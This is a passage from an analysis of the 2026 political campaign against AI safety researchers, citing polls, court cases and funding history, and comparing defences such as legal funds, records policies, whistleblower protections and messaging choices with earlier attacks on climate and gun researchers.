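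The campaign could also succeed without changing the national average, if it persuaded Republicans that fear of AI is the other party's position. Climate change became a partisan issue this way. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that views on AI did not closely follow party lines among 2,051 adults interviewed from 16 to 18 September. Other polls that autumn did find a gap between the parties, including the Politico poll (also covered in Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*), an AP-NORC poll (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026), and an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

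| Share who agreed | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity* | 70% | 60% | Cumhuriyet |
| AI development should pause* | 58% | 44% | The Blaze |
| AI carries a high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |
| Government should regulate AI more strictly | 80% | 61% | CNA |
| AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | Los Angeles Times |

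*Politico's pollsters grouped people by their vote in the 2024 presidential election.

Democrats were more worried than Republicans on every question, but about half or more of Republicans shared their concern on all but the one about extinction. The questions differ too much to tell whether the gap between the parties widened during the autumn. Pollsters would need to repeat one of the questions to find out.

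The exit polls from 3 November are even less useful for judging the campaign, because they concern data centres. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin report that NBC found 23 per cent of voters called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress and 33 per cent called it a major factor. (News reports differ on whether the question also mentioned AI.) Seventy-six per cent opposed a new data centre in their own community. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans were opposed too, though they still mainly voted Republican.

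An August survey of 1,000 adults gives a rough idea of how much of this opposition comes from distrust of AI. The researchers asked people to explain their views in their own words, and reported the results in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Environmental damage came up in 28 per cent of the answers, and a general distrust of AI and its industry in only 13 per cent.

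None of these questions measures trust in AI safety researchers. The public could lose confidence in them and still fear AI. The closest evidence concerns company leaders. Cumhuriyet reports that about half of the people in Politico's poll thought AI executives sincerely believed their own warnings, while 26 per cent called the warnings marketing. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in those leaders. This distrust is a problem for safety researchers who work at the companies or take money from their staff.

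### How long did earlier losses take?

The Dickey Amendment came nearly three years after the best-known study of guns in the home. Stanford gave up most of its election work about eighteen months after the first blog posts attacking the Election Integrity Partnership, and the National Science Foundation began cancelling misinformation grants almost two and a half years after those posts. If the heaviest losses to AI safety research came after similar delays, they would fall between early 2028 and late 2029, counting from the September campaign, or about a year earlier, counting from David Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" charge in October 2025.

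Two cases are too few for a forecast. Climate science and tobacco research also came under long attack, and neither field lost most of its funding. Much of the delay in the two cases also came from opponents needing to gain control of the funding first. The gun clause passed after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, and the misinformation grants ended after Trump returned to office. Opponents of AI safety research already control the executive branch, which is why CAISI was harmed first. They don't control Coefficient Giving, and they lose control of Congress in January.

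## Which defences from earlier episodes would work for AI safety?

Legal preparation helped earlier fields most, such as having a lawyer who already knew the subject and an employer willing to go to court. AI safety groups could copy several of these measures cheaply. The evidence is weaker for changing how researchers behave in public, such as leaving campaigns to others or choosing less alarming words, and each of these changes can give critics a new complaint. Of these defences, suing the attackers has the worst record.

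### Legal defence funds

Climate scientists set up the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund in 2011, while sceptical groups were suing for Michael Mann's emails. Colleagues and members of the public donated money for legal fees, and by January 2012 an existing nonprofit was administering the fund (Common Dreams, *Climate Science Legal Defense Fund Gets New Backing*, 2012). The fund's lawyers now advise scientists for free. By its own count, the fund has helped more than 400 people since 2011, including a record 72 in 2025 (*15 Years of Defending Science*, 2026).

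Those are the fund's own figures, and they count people helped rather than cases won. One public result came in a lawsuit by Judicial Watch, a conservative group, for the emails of climate scientists at a federal agency. The fund filed a brief supporting the scientists, and in August 2017 the court ruled that the agency could keep the emails private. ThinkProgress reported that Judicial Watch did not appeal. Government lawyers ran the defence, first under Obama and then under Trump, so the fund's brief may have made little difference.

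The fund probably matters more to people without a government behind them. Its *2025 Impact Report* describes a professor (under a false name) whose research had helped win a case against fossil fuel companies. Her opponents then sued for her work and private correspondence, and the fund helped defend her. In his essay with Hotez, Mann calls this tactic the "Serengeti Strategy", in which attackers single out one vulnerable scientist as a warning to the rest.

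AI safety groups also have to arrange legal help and insurance before they need them. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas in OpenAI's dispute with Elon Musk. Encode's lawyer worked for free, but insurers turned down the founder of The Midas Project after his subpoena, and at least one cited the dispute, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

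Sharing the cost would make this affordable. In an invented example, 40 groups each have a 5 per cent chance per year of receiving a legal demand that costs $180,000 to answer. A shared fund would spend $360,000 a year on average, or $9,000 per group. But legal demands can arrive in batches, as those from OpenAI did. Seven in one summer would cost $1.26 million, so the fund would need three or four years' contributions in reserve.

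The fund would also need a donor that opponents couldn't easily use against it. If Coefficient Giving paid for everything, the fund would become part of the network that critics describe. Taking clients who disagree with AI safety researchers would also help. FIRE, an American free-speech group, published a law article against abusive records requests that covers professors who work on climate change and on religious liberty, so it is hard to dismiss as one side's complaint.

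### Employers who pay the legal bills

The University of Virginia went to court to keep Mann's records from the state's attorney general, and won. Stanford also defended its misinformation researchers, and in 2024 an unnamed person told the *Washington Post* that the lawsuits and inquiries had cost the university millions of dollars. But Stanford then gave up most of the election work and did not renew Renée DiResta's contract. A promise to pay legal costs protects researchers from bankruptcy, but their employer can still decide that the research isn't worth the trouble. A better commitment would also guarantee their jobs until the dispute ends.

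University lawyers work for the university, whose interests may differ from a professor's. At the University of Michigan, a faculty group worked with outside lawyers, and without the university's legal office, to produce the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *FOIA Guidance for Faculty* (2026), which explains how to handle records requests.

Few AI safety researchers have an employer like the University of Virginia. A nonprofit with ten staff can promise to pay their legal costs, but only as far as its savings allow. Inside an AI company, the employer may be the opponent. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes critics who think OpenAI was punishing the researchers for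 raising concerns. Nobody has published what they shared, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

Company staff therefore need legal protection. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, while many of the risks that worry AI researchers involve nothing illegal. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story.

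A bipartisan bill in Congress would protect AI company staff and contractors who report public dangers as well as violations. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, tried to get it passed quickly in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

### Suing the attackers

Mann's defamation suit shows that suing can be costly even for a scientist who wins. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the jury awarded him $1 from each of two writers for the harm, plus punitive damages of $1 million from one and $1,000 from the other. The judge later cut the $1 million award to $5,000, which reduced Mann's total to $6,002.

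The judge had also ordered Mann to pay $530,000 of *National Review*'s legal costs, under a law that protects speakers from lawsuits meant to silence them. Another order, in May 2025, awarded $477,350.80 to one of the writers and the think tank that had published him, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Mann v. National Review, Inc*. Mann's lawyers had shown the jury an exhibit about lost grants that gave a figure of $9,713,924 instead of the correct $112,000. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion to Reconsider* (2026) upheld the judge's finding of bad faith and set the penalty at about $28,000. When the judge first made that finding, in March 2025, Mann wrote on X that neither he nor his lawyers had done anything wrong, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

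*National Review* later gave up its claim in return for Mann dropping an appeal (Mann 2025, *Update on NRO Defamation Litigation*). The remaining orders against him total about $505,000, more than 80 times what he won, and he must also pay his own lawyers. Mann points out that the jury's finding of defamation stands, and some scientists may value that more than the money. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed Nina Jankowicz's defamation suit against Fox News, ruling that most of the statements were about the government board she had led or were opinion.

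Few attacks on AI safety researchers would support a defamation suit. American courts protect opinions, such as calling researchers "doomers" or a "cult". A false claim of fact, such as that a researcher faked a result, might support a suit, but a well-known researcher would have to prove that the writer knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Suing would also let the defendant's lawyers demand the researcher's files, including private chats.

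The law that cost Mann so much could help AI safety groups that are sued, and many states have a similar one. If a company sued a small nonprofit over a critical report, such a law might let the nonprofit get the case dismissed early and recover its costs. But Mondaq's *A Defining Year For Defamation* warns that defendants can no longer count on appeals under these laws to pause a case.

### A wider range of donors

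When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention withdrew from gun violence research, private foundations kept some researchers working. California later paid $5 million for a research centre that opened at one of its state universities in 2017, and in 2018 a private foundation pledged $20 million for studies across the country. This money kept the field going, but most of it came some twenty years after the Dickey Amendment.

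AI safety research is in a better position because it is finding new donors before losing the old one. But much of the new money will come from Anthropic's staff, and donors who share an employer don't spread the risk much. Donors with different politics, or with no stake in AI, would protect the field better, although they may want different research.

A group could limit how much it takes from any one donor, but that is expensive. Suppose a nonprofit receives $2 million a year from Coefficient Giving and $1 million from everyone else. If it decided that no donor could supply more than half its budget, it would have to turn down $1 million, a third of its income, until it found other supporters.

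Publishing a list of donors is easier. The San Francisco Standard's *OpenAI thinks its critics are funded by billionaires* (2025) quotes OpenAI's lawyer as saying that the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funding. A company can hardly argue that it needs a subpoena to get information that is already on a website. But some donors will object, and critics can use the list. The Stanford Review, for example, traced Encode's links to effective altruism through supporters that Encode had disclosed.

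### Records policies

The scientists at East Anglia had not agreed in advance on what they would release, so they improvised when the requests came, and Phil Jones asked colleagues to delete emails. A written policy would have given them something to follow. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *A Pocket Guide for Scientists* (2024) recommends using personal devices and accounts only for personal messages. This keeps a researcher's family and medical correspondence out of a search, though their work can still be searched.

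At public universities in the United States, the protection of scientific records also depends on state law. The fund's *Open Records Guides* page grades each state on how well its law protects these records. Only Delaware and Pennsylvania earned an A, and four states have no protection for science. Staff at an AI safety laboratory in a state university should learn their state's rules before they write anything they wouldn't want made public.

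Private nonprofits can decide how long to keep most messages. A sensible policy would keep data, code and test logs for years so that others can check the results, delete routine chat after a fixed period, and name the person who calls the lawyer. If a group produces 20,000 messages a year and review costs $3 per message, reviewing three years of messages would cost $180,000, compared with $60,000 if it had kept only one year's.

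The main restriction on deleting old messages is timing. METR can't start deleting old messages about OpenAI now that a federal investigation covers it, because it has to preserve evidence. A group that deletes its messages also loses its own history, including messages that might have proved it innocent.

An evaluator's contracts with AI companies should say what happens when a regulator demands confidential material. In particular, they should require the evaluator to warn the company before complying, so that the company can object in court.

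### Scientific societies

In 2005 Joe Barton, the Republican chairman of a House committee, demanded data, computer code and funding records from Mann and two colleagues. The American Association for the Advancement of Science protested, and so did another Republican chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, who asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the science. The academy's 2006 report broadly supported the researchers' main finding but expressed less confidence in their conclusions about earlier centuries and criticised some of their statistics. Barton held hearings, but Congress did not act against the scientists.

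The defence against Barton was helped by a respected body that could say the work was basically sound, and by a senior member of his own party who wanted to hear its view. AI safety researchers may have similar political allies, since several Republican senators have defended testing or proposed rules. But no respected body could give the same backing to their largest claim, that advanced systems could escape human control, because AI experts disagree about it. Many members of computing societies also work for AI companies.

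A society can still defend a fair procedure without endorsing a finding. It could say that a demand for ten years of a researcher's emails is excessive even if most of its members think the researcher is wrong. Societies can also teach people their rights. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's lawyers spoke at several societies' annual conferences in 2025, according to the fund's *2025*. In June 2026 they gave a webinar in an American Geophysical Union series on how scientists can lawfully take part in politics. The big AI conferences could copy this at almost no cost. But these societies may hardly know the AI safety researchers who publish mainly on web forums.

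### Publishing data and methods

The inquiry into the East Anglia emails could test the temperature record because the underlying data was mostly public. The Climatic Research Unit would have been in a much stronger position in 2009 if it had also published its list of stations. AI evaluators can do better by announcing, before a test, what they will measure and what result would worry them. Critics then can't fairly accuse them of searching the results afterwards for something alarming.

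Evaluators can't publish everything, because some details could help attackers, and developers could train models on released test questions, which would make the scores meaningless. One partial solution is for evaluators to publish a digital fingerprint of the test file, a short code computed from its contents, before running the test. An inspector who later receives the file can compute the code again to confirm that the evaluator did not rewrite the test after seeing the results. The inspector still has to judge whether the test was any good.

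Openness about ideas is riskier than openness about data. The Economist's leader in the Hindustan Times says effective altruists "will enthusiastically debate any topic, however controversial". The Stanford Review built much of its case from public forum accounts, conference talks and donation records. A more secretive field would have given the Review's reporters less to quote, but they could then have asked what it was hiding, the question that did so much damage at East Anglia.

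Outsiders need results, methods and donors' names to judge whether the research is reliable. Publishing donors' names also gives critics less of a story than they would have if they uncovered a hidden donor. Outsiders don't need a researcher's half-finished thought experiments to check a test result, so researchers could publish less speculation under their own names, though they would lose some of the quick criticism that forums provide. Deleting old posts would be a mistake, because copies survive and attention would shift to the deletion.

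Effective altruist groups chose to be more open in autumn 2026. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that he saw the scrutiny as a chance to explain the movement instead of retreating. Peter Singer defended the movement in a newspaper column, while Dario Amodei distanced himself from it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader, though he admits that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Without a spokesperson, a movement also has nobody who can disown a member's strange opinion on everyone's behalf.

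It is too early to say whether the explanations persuaded anyone. Whenever effective altruists explain why they care about AI, they draw attention to the connection that the White House memo attacked, which is a drawback for AI safety research. Researchers outside the movement would do better to explain their own work.

### Leaving the campaigning to others

Gun researchers who compared guns with cigarettes, and tobacco researchers who campaigned for smoking bans, gave their opponents a reason to call them activists. Researchers can avoid giving that reason by publishing findings and letting other organisations argue for laws, but this won't prevent every attack. Opponents attacked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change even though it has tried this for decades, under rules that require its reports to be neutral on policy.

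AI safety research faced a similar attack in September 2026, when Foundation for Freedom Online, the blog that helped start the campaign against misinformation research, published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). The report compares AI safety experts to what the blog calls the "censorship industry". One of its targets is METR, which tests models and leaves most of the campaigning to others. The report objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Keeping research separate from campaigning did not prevent the attack, but it may have left the blog with weaker material, since an opinion about borders has nothing to do with whether METR's tests are accurate.

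Campaigning may also do less harm to a scientist's reputation than researchers fear. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a social media post by an invented climate scientist. In some versions he reported a finding, and in others he urged a policy. People found him about equally credible in every version except the one in which he called for more nuclear power stations. The experiment tested a single post by a stranger, not years of attacks on a real person. Still, it suggests that the harm depends on which policy a scientist supports, so a call to halt AI development might damage a researcher's credibility more than a call for companies to report accidents.

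If scientists stay out of politics, nobody may use their findings. Legislators rarely read technical reports, and the people who do, such as company lobbyists, may not want to pass them on. The ozone chemist Sherwood Rowland asked what the point was of learning to predict a disaster if scientists then only waited for it to happen. He campaigned successfully for a ban on CFCs and also won a Nobel Prize.

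Some research reaches lawmakers without its authors' help. For example, Senator Josh Hawley cited METR's and Redwood Research's findings about the Hugging Face attack in his questions to OpenAI. But that attack was already front-page news. AI safety findings are most often about dangers that haven't happened yet, and somebody needs to explain those to lawmakers.

Full separation would therefore sacrifice too much, but partial separation is workable. Researchers can testify when lawmakers ask and say what each option would probably do, while a different organisation campaigns for a particular bill. This arrangement convinces outsiders only if the two organisations have different boards and donors. The Center for AI Safety's political arm helped to sponsor a California bill, and legislators could hardly be expected to distinguish the arm from the center. Researchers who want to campaign can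 also do so as private citizens, in their own time and with their own money.

### Less alarming words

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) has the best evidence on how to talk about AI risk. In October 2025 the researchers asked 1,063 Americans which warnings would make them more likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so they couldn't call all of them important.

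Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest existential risk did poorly because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to dangers they can imagine happening to them.

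The test only ranked the messages against one another, so a message could finish last and still persuade many people. It did not measure whether anyone signed a petition or trusted the speaker, and it took place before the events of 2026 put AI's dangers in the news. Focus groups showed that people who worry about their jobs rarely see the problem as political, so even the winning theme might not produce much action.

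Zvi gives a contrary example in Representative Greg Casar, who began to take extinction seriously after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In autumn 2026 Soares went to Washington to meet one member of Congress, and about six came with questions. The pollster David Shor found that 64 per cent of voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival, but AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues by importance. Casar is only one case, and Zvi has argued for years that people should state frightening claims plainly. But the two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a message that doesn't move most voters can still persuade legislators.

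Trippenbach and colleagues recommend mobilising people around jobs and children, partly to create demand for rules that would also reduce the larger danger. Softer words become risky here, because a parent who joined a campaign about chatbots and later learned that its organisers mainly feared extinction might feel used. David Sacks already accuses Amodei of having a hidden agenda. The tobacco industry's "sound science" group lost its credibility when people learned its real purpose. AI safety researchers would find a second purpose even harder to hide, because so many of them have written publicly about extinction, and opponents could easily quote those posts against a campaign about children.

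A group can choose to emphasise a subject without being misleading if it works on that subject. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people in the test. Many AI safety researchers study whether models could help someone build such weapons, so they can honestly talk to Republicans about that risk. A group that has never studied children's use of chatbots would be raising that subject only for its appeal. Whatever a group emphasises, it should also state its largest fear in the same document.

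### The defences compared

The defences that would suit AI safety research best come first in the table.

| Defence | Evidence from earlier episodes | Fit with AI safety research | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records policy agreed in advance | East Anglia's lack of one led to improvised refusals and requests to delete emails | Good, but too late for groups that already expect a demand | Lost history; deletion can look suspicious |
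| Legal defence fund | The climate fund has helped over 400 people; few outcomes are public | Good: most groups are small and have few lawyers | Large reserves, and a donor that critics may attack |
| Publishing data and methods | Public data let an inquiry confirm the warming trend | Good for most results; partial for dangerous or confidential tests | Developers can train on published tests |
| More donors | Foundations and California kept some gun research going | Good, but much of the new money comes from Anthropic's staff | Turning down grants |
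| Employer pays legal costs | Virginia won in court; Stanford paid, then cut the work | Good at universities, weak at small nonprofits, poor inside AI companies | Legal fees, perhaps for years |
| Support from scientific societies | Societies and a Republican ally helped Mann in 2005 and 2006 | Partial: experts disagree about the largest risk, but could defend fair procedure | Time spent publishing and working outside the field's own circles |
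| Separating research from campaigning | The UN climate panel stayed neutral and opponents still attacked it | Partial: METR became a target anyway | Findings may go unused |
| Less alarming words | Jobs and children beat extinction in one test; a tobacco front group shows the danger of concealment | Partial: honest only where a group works on the subject | Accusations of a hidden agenda |
| Explaining effective altruism publicly | No close precedent; groups began in autumn 2026 | Untested | Ties AI safety research more closely to the movement |
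| Suing attackers | Mann won $6,002 and faced orders to pay about $505,000 | Poor: most of the insults are opinion | Legal fees, and opponents can demand the researcher's files |
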